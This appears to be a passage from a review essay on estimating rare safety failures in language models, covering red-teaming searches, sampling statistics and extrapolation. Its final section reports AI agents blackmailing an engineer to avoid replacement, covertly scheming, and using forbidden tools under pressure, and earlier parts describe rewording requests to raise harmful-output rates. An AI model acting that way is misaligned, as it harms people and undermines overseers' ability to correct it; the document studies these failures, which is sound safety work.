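- The rewriter leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.

Take an unsafe prompt at a distance d from the border of the safe region, where the score equals the threshold τ. The rewriter does not move the border, so it can move the unsafe prompt to a place at most K × d from the border. The score there is at least

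τ − L × K × d.

A prompt just inside the unsafe region therefore can't end up far below the threshold τ. But it may not stay unsafe, because the guaranteed score is lower than τ. To show that prompts stay unsafe, the theorem also requires scores in the region to be well above τ and to fall slowly along the path on which the rewriter moves the prompts.

The measured values make the guarantee very weak. For Llama-3-8B, Munshi and colleagues estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 to 23 across the three defences they tried. Even with the smallest K, the guaranteed score reaches zero at a distance of about 0.006. If the distances refer to the map, where a cell is 0.04 wide, that is about a seventh of one cell. No score can be below zero, so the formula gives no information beyond that distance. A bound this loose is hard to violate, and Munshi and colleagues report that none of their tests did.

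Munshi and colleagues restrict their claim to gradual rewriting of the input in single-message exchanges, so the theorem also leaves out the fixes that developers use most. Retraining changes how the model responds to a prompt, not the prompt itself, and an output filter acts after the model has replied.

The experiment with the rewriters is more informative, although its interpretation again depends on the empty cells. With a rewriter that followed a set of written principles, the unsafe share of the filled cells fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, and the number of unsafe cells from 370 to about 107. If the missing cells are now safe, the unsafe share of the grid dropped from at least 59% to 17%, which would be a large improvement. If the search failed to reach them, the share could be as high as 98%, and the rewriter may have achieved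 nothing. A developer who reported only the 91.5% would leave readers unaware of both possibilities.

### Scoring a kind of question

In abstractive red-teaming, which Rahn and colleagues developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, a region is a description in ordinary language, for example "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They call the whole description a category and each sentence in it an attribute.

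To score categories, they first collected 1.4 million messages that people had sent to chatbots, mostly from public chat logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten attributes. The team then trained one small model to write categories like those in the data and another to write realistic messages that fit a given category. The second model writes 16 messages for the category under test, and the target model answers each of them. A scoring model, trained separately for each principle that the target model should follow, rates how badly each answer violates it. The category's score is the average,

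R(c) = [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x₁₆, y₁₆)] / 16,

where x is a message, y is the answer to it and r is the rating. The scoring model learned from pairs of exchanges, each labelled with which of the two was worse. Its ratings have no natural unit, can be negative, and allow comparisons only within one principle.

Sixteen answers are enough to find kinds of question that often lead to violations. If 29% of the messages in a category lead to a violation, the chance that all 16 answers are fine is less than 1 in 200. That chance rises to 44% at a violation rate of 5% and 85% at a rate of 1%, so this search would usually miss a category with a 1% rate.

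Rahn and colleagues use two algorithms to search for high-scoring categories. One of them, category-level reinforcement learning, rewards the category-writing model when its categories score well. It does not change the message-writing model, so the search cannot drift towards strange wording that no user would type. The search can still add attributes to a category, and some of its best categories had ten or more.

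Query-category iteration leaves both models unchanged and keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads them and lists five attributes that the messages share. The software then drops some of the attributes, writes messages for the resulting broader categories, adds messages from random categories, and puts the worst exchanges back into the pool. Suppose all five messages are in Russian and ask about Paris, but only the topic matters. Messages about Paris in other languages will then get equally bad answers and enter the pool, so the next list of attributes will probably not mention Russian. If the language does matter, those messages will get better answers and stay out of the pool.

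The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories, which is roughly what a developer would see by releasing the model and watching. Each method could send 102,400 messages to the target model. The comparison covered all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B and four for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini, and both algorithms beat random sampling every time. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best random category scored 1.46, against 10.1 for query-category iteration and 10.9 for reinforcement learning. For the principle against encouraging illegal activity, the scores were −1.63, 2.13 and 2.40, in the same order.

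Those comparisons don't show how well the method finds failures on innocent questions, because Rahn and colleagues ran them without the filter they use for that purpose, which gives the minimum score to messages that openly ask for bad behaviour. The winning category for abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, was messages ordering the model to insult the user in Spanish. The filtered searches found categories of innocent questions, but the paper presents these only as examples and doesn't compare them with random sampling. The three Claude models in the study appear only among those examples.

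When users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, it often suggested fraud. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B for a timeline of future technology, it often predicted that AI would rule or wipe out humanity. According to Rahn and colleagues, such predictions were far more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

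A tester who changes one condition at a time can miss such a combination. She might ask a question about cooking in English, then translate it, then ask for a list, then return to English prose and ask about the future, without ever testing the new language, format and topic together. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations arise when developers train a model on separate batches of data, so that it picks up accidental links between, say, a format and a tone.

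A stricter judge might not count many of these answers as advocating AI supremacy, since a timeline in which AI takes over may be a prediction or science fiction.

### Dropping and swapping attributes

Once a search has found a category, researchers can test its attributes individually. In one case Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood and family in China, which broke the principle that a model should not claim a life history. The category had five attributes: the message was concise, was in Chinese, and requested an essay about the Spring Festival, a given length and a casual style. Rahn and colleagues removed each attribute in turn, measured how often the behaviour still occurred, and permanently dropped the one whose removal made the least difference. They repeated this until one attribute was left. They dropped conciseness first, then the length, the language and the casual style,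 leaving only the request for an essay about the Spring Festival.

The order suggests that topic and style did most of the work. It is less clear how much the language mattered, because removing an attribute does not rule it out. A model asked to write messages about the Spring Festival may well write many of them in Chinese without being told to. (Someone who asks for a casual essay about a holiday may also want an invented narrator.)

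Replacing an attribute with a similar one avoids the problem with removing it. In a fresh set of messages asking in Russian for a specific number of drawbacks of Paris from a tourist's point of view, Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a menace 29% of the time. Rahn and colleagues tried five replacements for each of the four attributes, such as Polish for Russian, Rome for Paris and travel bloggers for tourists, and all 20 lowered the rate.

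From this they conclude that the search had reached a local peak. To find the boundary, a developer has to start from that peak and keep swapping, in several directions, until the rate falls below her threshold. If the rate with Polish were 10% and her threshold were 5%, Polish would be less dangerous than Russian but still inside the boundary.

### Where a fix has to reach

A category is more useful than a cell for planning a fix. A developer who reads "casual essays about the Spring Festival" knows what kind of training examples to write. The message-writing model can produce hundreds of them, and she can keep some back to test the repaired model. Rahn and colleagues suggest using categories to write training data or to amend the principles, though they have not tried either. A cell at 0.5 on one axis and 0.7 on the other gives her no topic to write about. Munshi and colleagues also withhold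 the prompts stored in the cells, to avoid helping attackers, so a deployer who sees only the published map has only the coordinates. The deployer could still use the map to compare two versions of a model, provided that the empty cells are properly labelled.

Using categories carries the opposite risk, that the fix will be too narrow. Both algorithms search for the worst-scoring description, and reinforcement learning tends to find it by adding details. For example, retraining the Paris model only on Russian messages about Paris could leave its answers to Polish questions about Rome unchanged. The versions of the category with dropped and swapped attributes test the fix better than the original category does.

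A category score, like the rates in WeirdChat, doesn't measure how often people send such messages. The models that write the categories and messages were trained on real chat logs, so people might plausibly ask about these categories, but the developer would need her own usage data to estimate the number of bad replies.

Nobody can list every possible kind of question, so the search over categories has no fixed total like the grid's 625 cells, and therefore no coverage figure or range for what remains. Each run of query-category iteration uses 15 separate searches because a single search quickly settles on whatever it finds first, which suggests there are many regions. A developer who has repaired the worst category cannot tell from its score how many others are left.

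Because she can run only a limited number of tests, she also has to decide how many to run around a known failure and how many in places nobody has tried. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lets software make this choice as the results come in. The software begins with broad coverage of a list of risk categories, using cases from existing benchmarks as seeds, and later runs more of its tests in categories that have already produced failures. It chooses between categories by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a plausible failure rate for each category from the evidence so far and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so the software still tests it occasionally.

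In every comparison they could make, Zhang and colleagues found a higher failure rate and average risk this way than by replaying the seed cases unchanged. Like WeirdChat's rates, these do not estimate how often failures occur in use, and the findings varied with the models that wrote and judged the tests. The software keeps a running average of the risk scores in each category, which is zero both for an untested category and for one where the target model has passed every test. Without the number of tests, which the software stores separately, a zero is as ambiguous as an empty cell on the grid.

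## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

Ten tests without a failure and ten thousand tests without a failure both give an observed failure rate of zero, but the true rate could be much higher after only ten. Surgeons have the same problem with a complication that none of their patients has had yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use a formula statisticians call the rule of three. After n operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

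### No failures in 1,000 tests

The rule carries over directly to a chatbot. Suppose that every test has the same probability p of showing the harmful behaviour and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row show nothing is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

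A developer who sees no harmful reply in 1,000 tests can put the failure rate at no more than about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 harmful replies a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that. To bring the limit down to one harmful reply a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

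The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on each of ten equally common topics and finds no failures. Averaging the ten separate limits gives a limit of 0.3% for the whole model, although the pooled 10,000 tests support a limit of 0.03%.

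Repeated questions cause the opposite error. Suppose that 1% of questions always lead to a harmful reply and the rest never do. A thousand different questions, chosen at random, would almost certainly include a bad one. If the thousand tests consist of 100 questions asked ten times each, there is a 37% chance that they include none. The tester has drawn only 100 questions, so her upper limit on the share of bad ones is 3%, not 0.3%.

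If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, 1,000 clean tests give only as much evidence as about 500 would with a judge that caught them all, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 0.6%.

### One question asked many times

Asking the same question repeatedly is still useful for finding out how the model answers that question. If its elicitation probability is p, the chance of at least one harmful output in N samples is

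1 − (1 − p)^N,

which approaches 1 as N grows, however small p is, unless it is exactly zero. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found the expected pattern on four sets of harmful requests: the more responses they sampled to each request, the more requests led to at least one unsafe response.

When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful questions, the number of questions that drew a harmful answer rose steeply with more samples for all five models. Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest figures, gave a harmful answer to one question (0.3%) with one sample per question and to 56 questions (17.9%) with all 10,000. Which model looked safer also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per question, but on more after about 1,000.

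These percentages count a question if even one of its 10,000 outputs is harmful, so they are a poor measure of how often a user would get a harmful answer. Each question's elicitation probability is a better one. A question with ten harmful outputs in 10,000 has an estimated probability of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Olmo-3-7B produced nothing harmful on 257 questions, but the probability for each could still be as high as 0.0003, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

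### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. With five models, 313 questions and 10,000 outputs per question, the judge has to assess more than 15 million outputs. Angell and colleagues therefore also tried importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. Like the propensity bound, it uses samples from a proposal, here an altered version of the target model that refuses less often. But it estimates the elicitation probability itself, while the propensity bound gives only a lower limit.

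For k outputs y₁ to y_k drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/k) × sum of B(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ|x) / q(yᵢ|x),

where B is again the judge's verdict (1 or 0), and p and q are the output's probabilities under the target model and the proposal.

Suppose the proposal gives a harmful reply half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target model. A sample of 1,000 replies then contains about 500 harmful ones, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. The total is 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated harmful-reply rate of 0.0001 for the target model. A tester sampling directly from the target model would need 10,000 replies to expect one harmful one.

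In the experiments, 1,000 outputs from the proposal generally gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report a ten- to twentyfold reduction in the number of outputs needed across all their benchmarks, which also covered flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent questions.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal fails in different ways from the target model. For example, a target model might give two kinds of harmful reply, A with probability 0.0001 and B with probability 0.0009, for a true total of 0.001. The proposal gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the proposal has a 99% chance of containing no B, and in that case the estimate is about 0.0001, ten times too low. If one B appears, it counts as 90 harmful outputs and the estimate rises to about 0.09, ninety times too high. These errors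 average out over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the calculation only once.

To reduce this danger, Angell and colleagues mixed some of the target model's word choices into the proposal, and let the target model finish replies that the altered model had begun. They then chose the mixture they expected to give the least variable estimates. Their comparison with ordinary sampling leaves out questions that produced no harmful output in 10,000 tries, so the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, are unchecked.

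The technique also requires access to the model's parameters, which deployers who use a closed model over the internet do not have. The experiments covered only single messages, and only models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Twenty-five wordings of one request

Because each estimate took less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure the 25 rewordings of each request. Rewording had raised Phi-4's probability on one request from about one in a million to 0.19, and rewording the same request had a similar effect on the other models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

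The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the result with new samples. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 ordinary outputs each from the original wording and from the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording can therefore make harmful outputs more likely, even if the tiny probabilities for some of the originals are uncertain.

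The boundary between safe and harmful inputs must be very rough. With a threshold of 0.01 for the probability of a harmful output, the original wording given to Phi-4 is about 10,000 times below the threshold, while a rewording that most people would take for the same question is above it. Sampling one wording 10,000 times therefore gives a good estimate for that wording but a poor one for the request in general. Even if the other 24 rewordings never led to a harmful output, the average probability over all 25 would be about 0.008, roughly 8,000 times the figure for the original.

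If the tester can collect only 1,000 outputs and wants to know how often people who make this request get a harmful answer, she should send 1,000 different wordings once each. She will not learn which wordings are the worst, because that takes several outputs per wording. The wordings also need to resemble what people type. The 25 in the experiment came from another language model, Grok-3, and users may phrase the request differently.

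### From a small test to a large deployment

Even a developer who knew the exact elicitation probability of each of 1,000 test questions would not know how high it gets among the millions of questions users will ask, some of which will be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues introduced a way to forecast this. Among 1,000 test questions, the tenth-highest probability is the level that only 1 question in 100 reaches, and the highest is the level that only 1 in 1,000 reaches. The method extends this trend to 1 in 100,000 and beyond.

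Plain probabilities are a poor scale for the purpose. If the worst 1 in 100 has p = 0.001 and the worst 1 in 1,000 has p = 0.01, continuing to multiply by ten gives a probability of 1 for the worst 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 for the worst 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so no forecast can imply a probability above 1.

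The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong with the Gumbel family. Let S(ψ) be the survival function, meaning the share of questions with a score above ψ. For high scores,

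S(ψ) ≈ 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants for the position and spread of the distribution. The second step works because 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one question in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

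The paper prints the last formula with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it and appears to be a misprint. To make a forecast, the tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in her test, calculates Q(n) for the size of the deployment, and converts it back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

In the example, the first two rows of this table are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

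| Worst 1 question in | Score | Elicitation probability | The same as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 | 10^−3 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | 10^−2 |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 | 10^−1.33 |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 | 10^−0.89 |

The score rises by about 0.41 in every row. In the last column, each exponent is two-thirds of the one above it. A developer who had never seen a question with a probability above 0.01 would thus expect one at about 0.13 among 100,000. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast would have been 0.99.)

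The same line gives the share of questions beyond the boundary. With a threshold of 0.05, none of the 1,000 test questions is on the harmful side, but the line reaches 0.05 at about 1 question in 11,500, so a million questions would include roughly 87 on that side.

Small errors in the test can cause much larger errors in the forecast. If the worst of the 1,000 questions had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.04, and if it had 0.02, the forecast would be 0.29. Using ten points instead of two makes the line somewhat more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which questions are in the test set. Their reason for choosing the Gumbel family is an analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training. That analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its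 forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used a small set of these questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

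Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 questions, 72% of the estimates were off by less than one power of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three powers of ten on average, a factor of over 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. But they would have badly misled a developer who wants to know whether a failure estimated at one in a billion is really one in a million.

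Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline probably did worse because the many ordinary questions determined the shape of the curve. In forecasts of the share of questions that would be over a threshold, the method was off by a factor of about six on average, and the baseline by a factor of several thousand.

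To save compute, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would have a probability above 0.5 of producing an answer with the keyword.

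Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates, which count any output that the judge finds harmful. They took their 7,725 reworded requests, put a random 30% into a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test questions with a probability of at most τ, the chance that n new questions include at least one above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

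For example, if 1% of the test questions are above τ, there is a 63% chance that 100 new questions include at least one that is. The forecasts matched the results on held-out questions well.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and rewordings of the same request could land in both. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them landed in the test set was about 1 in 7,500. Almost every "unseen" question was therefore a new wording of a request already in the test set. The formula also cannot extrapolate beyond the data. If the highest probability in the test set is 0.45, it puts the chance of meeting a question above 0.5 at zero, however many people use the model. Angell and colleagues suggest that combining the better estimates with the straight-line forecast could overcome this,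 but they did not try it.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

All these methods treat failures as interchangeable. A developer planning a fix also wants to know how much of the harm comes from kinds of failure that no test has turned up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, while breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

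f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 failures at random, sorts them into kinds, and finds 40 that are the only one of their kind. She can then estimate that about 4% (40/1,000) of future failures will be of a kind she has not seen. This is because a failure picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of being one of the 40, and would then be new to anyone who had seen only the other 999.

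If 1% of a million daily uses end in failure, there are 10,000 failures a day, and about 400 of them are of kinds the developer has not seen. If her fix removes all 150 kinds she has seen and causes no new problems, the residual risk is about 400 failures a day.

Those failures may be of many different kinds. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed with the Chao1 formula, which for large samples is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If 40 kinds of failure have been seen once and 20 twice, the formula gives 40 unseen kinds. The developer would have found only about 79% of the kinds, though those would account for 96% of the failures by volume.

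In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest finds some common species many times, some rare ones once, and misses others. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours and found no crash. But 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, there were 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen below one in a million.

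A crash on any path counts as a separate species, so an input that reveals a new crash always reveals a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a new crash, though it can be a very loose one. If the 63.6 million inputs had been independent draws, the rule of three would have put the chance of a crash below 5 in 100 million, about 150 times lower than that limit. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when testing has already found some failures and the tester wants to know what share of them she has yet to find, which she cannot learn from the rule of three.

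The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures. If she puts all 1,000 into one kind called "self-harm", no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. If she treats every transcript as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. In software testing, a tool that counts paths through the code does this sorting automatically, but for conversations somebody has to decide when two failures are the same. The most sensible rule is probably to count two failures as the same kind if the same fix would stop both.

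The estimate can also be too high when one test reveals several things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the hundredth run touches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. In total, 1,021 pieces have then been touched by only one run, so the Good-Turing formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one of these pieces. There are three, which gives 0.03. On real programs this method reduced the median error to a fifth. A long conversation with a chatbot can likewise contain several new kinds of failure. If the 40 kinds seen only once occurred in just 25 of 1,000 failed conversations, the better estimate is that 2.5% of future failed conversations will contain a new kind of failure.

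### Why an adaptive search biases the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate requires random draws, but most search methods for language models do not draw at random. An investigator model learns from its successes, and a search over kinds of question keeps returning to the worst exchanges. Suppose the developer in the example continues such a search from her 1,000 failures, and it produces 9,000 more, all variations on the most common kinds. The 40 unique failures are still unique, but n is now 10,000, so the estimate falls from 4% to 0.4% even though she has learned nothing about the unseen kinds.

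Many fuzzers adapt in the same way, by altering inputs that have previously reached new code. Böhme's first study found that the estimates still worked reasonably well, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimated the true risk. The chance of finding a particular error rises as an adaptive search gets closer to it, while the estimate reflects earlier stages, when the chance was lower. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches her target might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk reaches it.

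Lee and Böhme find the opposite error, that the Good-Turing formula overestimates when one run reveals many connected things. A tester whose search adapts and whose transcripts each contain several failures may not know which error is larger. The safest course is to use the adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample, uninfluenced by any search, to estimate what remains.

### What the methods assume about future use

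A sample is random only with respect to the population it was drawn from, so every estimate described so far assumes that future inputs will come from the same mixture as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues make this assumption for their forecasts, but note that real adversaries may instead adjust their questions to the model.

A developer can account for some changes in use without new tests, by changing the weights of regions she has already measured. Suppose requests for stories have an elicitation probability of 0.12 and make up 1% of use. They contribute 0.12 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If they grow to 10% of use, they contribute 1.2 points, provided that people still ask for the same sort of stories.

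Reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate in a region from which no test input was drawn. Suppose a model has passed 1,000 random tests, and a deployer then builds it into a homework app for teenagers that comes to account for 2% of all use. None of the tests resembled that use. The upper limit on the failure rate for the other 98% is still 0.3%, but the rate in the app could be anything from 0 to 100%. The limit for the model as a whole therefore rises to about 2.3%, or from 3,000 to nearly 23,000 harmful replies in a million uses. Almost all of the increase comes from not having tested the app's kind of use. The developer can calculate this limit only if it knows what share of use the app accounts for.

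More tests of the old kind would not help. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The "unseen kinds" in a Good-Turing estimate are those that the same sampling method could produce but has not yet produced. With single-message tests, the estimate can fall towards zero while failures that need a long conversation remain as common as before. The straight-line forecast has the same limitation, because a line extended from 1,000 single messages to a billion still describes only single messages.

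In security testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certificates should state the conditions under which their guarantees hold, such as that an attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester had. A developer could likewise publish, next to a failure rate, where the test inputs came from, how long the conversations were, and which languages and tools they covered. The deployer of the homework app would then see that the rate does not apply to teenagers, and could draw her own sample before opening the app to them.

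Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer can track the highest elicitation probabilities among the questions people ask and refit the line as new questions come in, so the sample changes as use changes. But the first people to ask questions from an unexplored region receive the model's answers before anyone has estimated the risk there.

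## Varying one scenario: the blackmail tests

AI agents were one such unexplored region. An agent uses tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later acknowledged in *Teaching Claude Why* that the vast majority of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. A test set in a fictional office showed how an agent could go wrong, and researchers have since varied it to find which conditions matter.

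### The invented company

In May 2025, Anthropic described the test in Claude Opus 4's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. According to Fortune (2025), the emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace Opus 4, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

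The programmer Simon Willison quotes further details from the card. The model had standing instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In one variant, the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and the rate was higher when the emails implied the replacement had different values.

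Later in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and varied the threat of replacement, the conflict of goals and the instructions. They called the behaviour agentic misalignment. A chart that Willison reproduces shows five of the models' blackmail rates over 100 runs each, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta at 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 at 79%.

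### Changing one condition at a time

Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer even when the model replacing it shared its values, so a conflict of values was not necessary for the behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that the follow-up study also found blackmail where the replacement had identical goals. These variants all kept the threat of replacement, so they do not show what would happen without it.

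The choice of model can also matter more than any detail of the story. *TrustMI* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on six open-weight models, giving each an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. With so few runs, the true rate for each of those five could still be as high as about 13%. A small model may also have scored zero only because it failed to connect the affair with the threat.

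The researchers then steered each model along an internal dimension meant to control how much it trusts its user. At five settings from one end to the other, Qwen 3.5 27B's rates were 8%, 52%, 76%, 92% and 48%. A tester who tried only the first four settings would have expected the rate to stay high at the fifth.

### Conditions that work together

Changing one condition at a time can miss a harmful combination, as with the requests in Chinese for a timeline of future technology. It can also mislead a tester who starts from the combination. Suppose a model blackmails in 1% of runs when it faces only a threat, 1% when it has only a conflicting goal, and 60% when it has both. Removing either condition lowers the rate by 59 points, so the tester may attribute nearly the whole effect to either one.

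*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports two experiments that used the same model and scenarios but differed in how strictly the software blocked harmful tool calls. The measured effects of other conditions depended on this starting point.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of an explicit long-term goal and of pressure, separately and together, in 400 scenarios. With neither, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs, meaning that they covertly pursued a goal other than their task. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. The explicit goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures, and adding pressure made little further difference.

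The design partly explains why giving the agent a goal had such a large effect. Some of the assigned goals asked for the harmful outcome almost directly, for example by telling the agent to ensure its own continued deployment. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a hint. On transcripts labelled by people, their judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. These figures are possible together only if the judge flagged every transcript in the sample, so some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

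Testers cannot try every combination. The 12 conditions that Järviniemi and colleagues varied, such as the threat to the AI and the date of the scenario, allow about 7.4 million. Starting from one combination and changing one condition at a time would cover only 42 of them. The team instead drew combinations at random, collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments, and fitted the formula

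log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where P is the probability of an unauthorised action, F₁ to F₁₂ are the conditions, b is a starting level and each c is the effect of one condition.

The quantity P/(1 − P) is the odds. If two conditions each multiply the odds by ten, a rate of 1% becomes 9% with either one and 50% with both. Adding the two increases in percentage points would give only 17%. The formula therefore allows conditions to have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, but only by multiplying the odds. It can't represent two conditions that have no effect alone but a large effect together.

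Järviniemi and colleagues found large effects from stated goals, goal conflicts, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently. Conditions that bear on the AI's strategic interests, such as threats, explained about as much of the behaviour as conditions that do not, such as the date or the wording of instructions. If agents misbehaved mainly to preserve themselves, the strategic conditions should have explained more.

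They also warn that circular analysis can exaggerate the effect of a threat. If a tester tunes a threatening scenario until the model misbehaves, almost any later change is likely to lower the rate of misbehaviour. A drop after removing the threat therefore does not show a general tendency to self-preservation. The team reduced this problem by tuning its scenarios on random combinations of conditions.

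### Twelve levels of pressure

Researchers can also map a behaviour by varying one condition in small steps. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) gave agents a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that the instructions forbade. The safe tool always returned an error. If the agent kept using the safe tool or gave up, the software sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, lost revenue or the agent's own replacement. A run counted as harmful if the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

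Across 12 models, the average rate of harmful tool use was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. When the harmful tool had an innocuous name, the final rate was 64.2%, although the instructions still described its consequences. For o4-mini, renaming the tool alone raised the final rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. A developer who tested only tools with alarming names would greatly underestimate how far the behaviour extends.

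In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) attribute the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% to stress. However, the agents under pressure also had 13 stages at which they could fail instead of one. The last column below shows what the final rate would have been if the chance of failure at every stage had been the same as at the first.

| Model | Rate without pressure | Rate by the end | Expected from 13 equal chances |
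|---|---|---|---|
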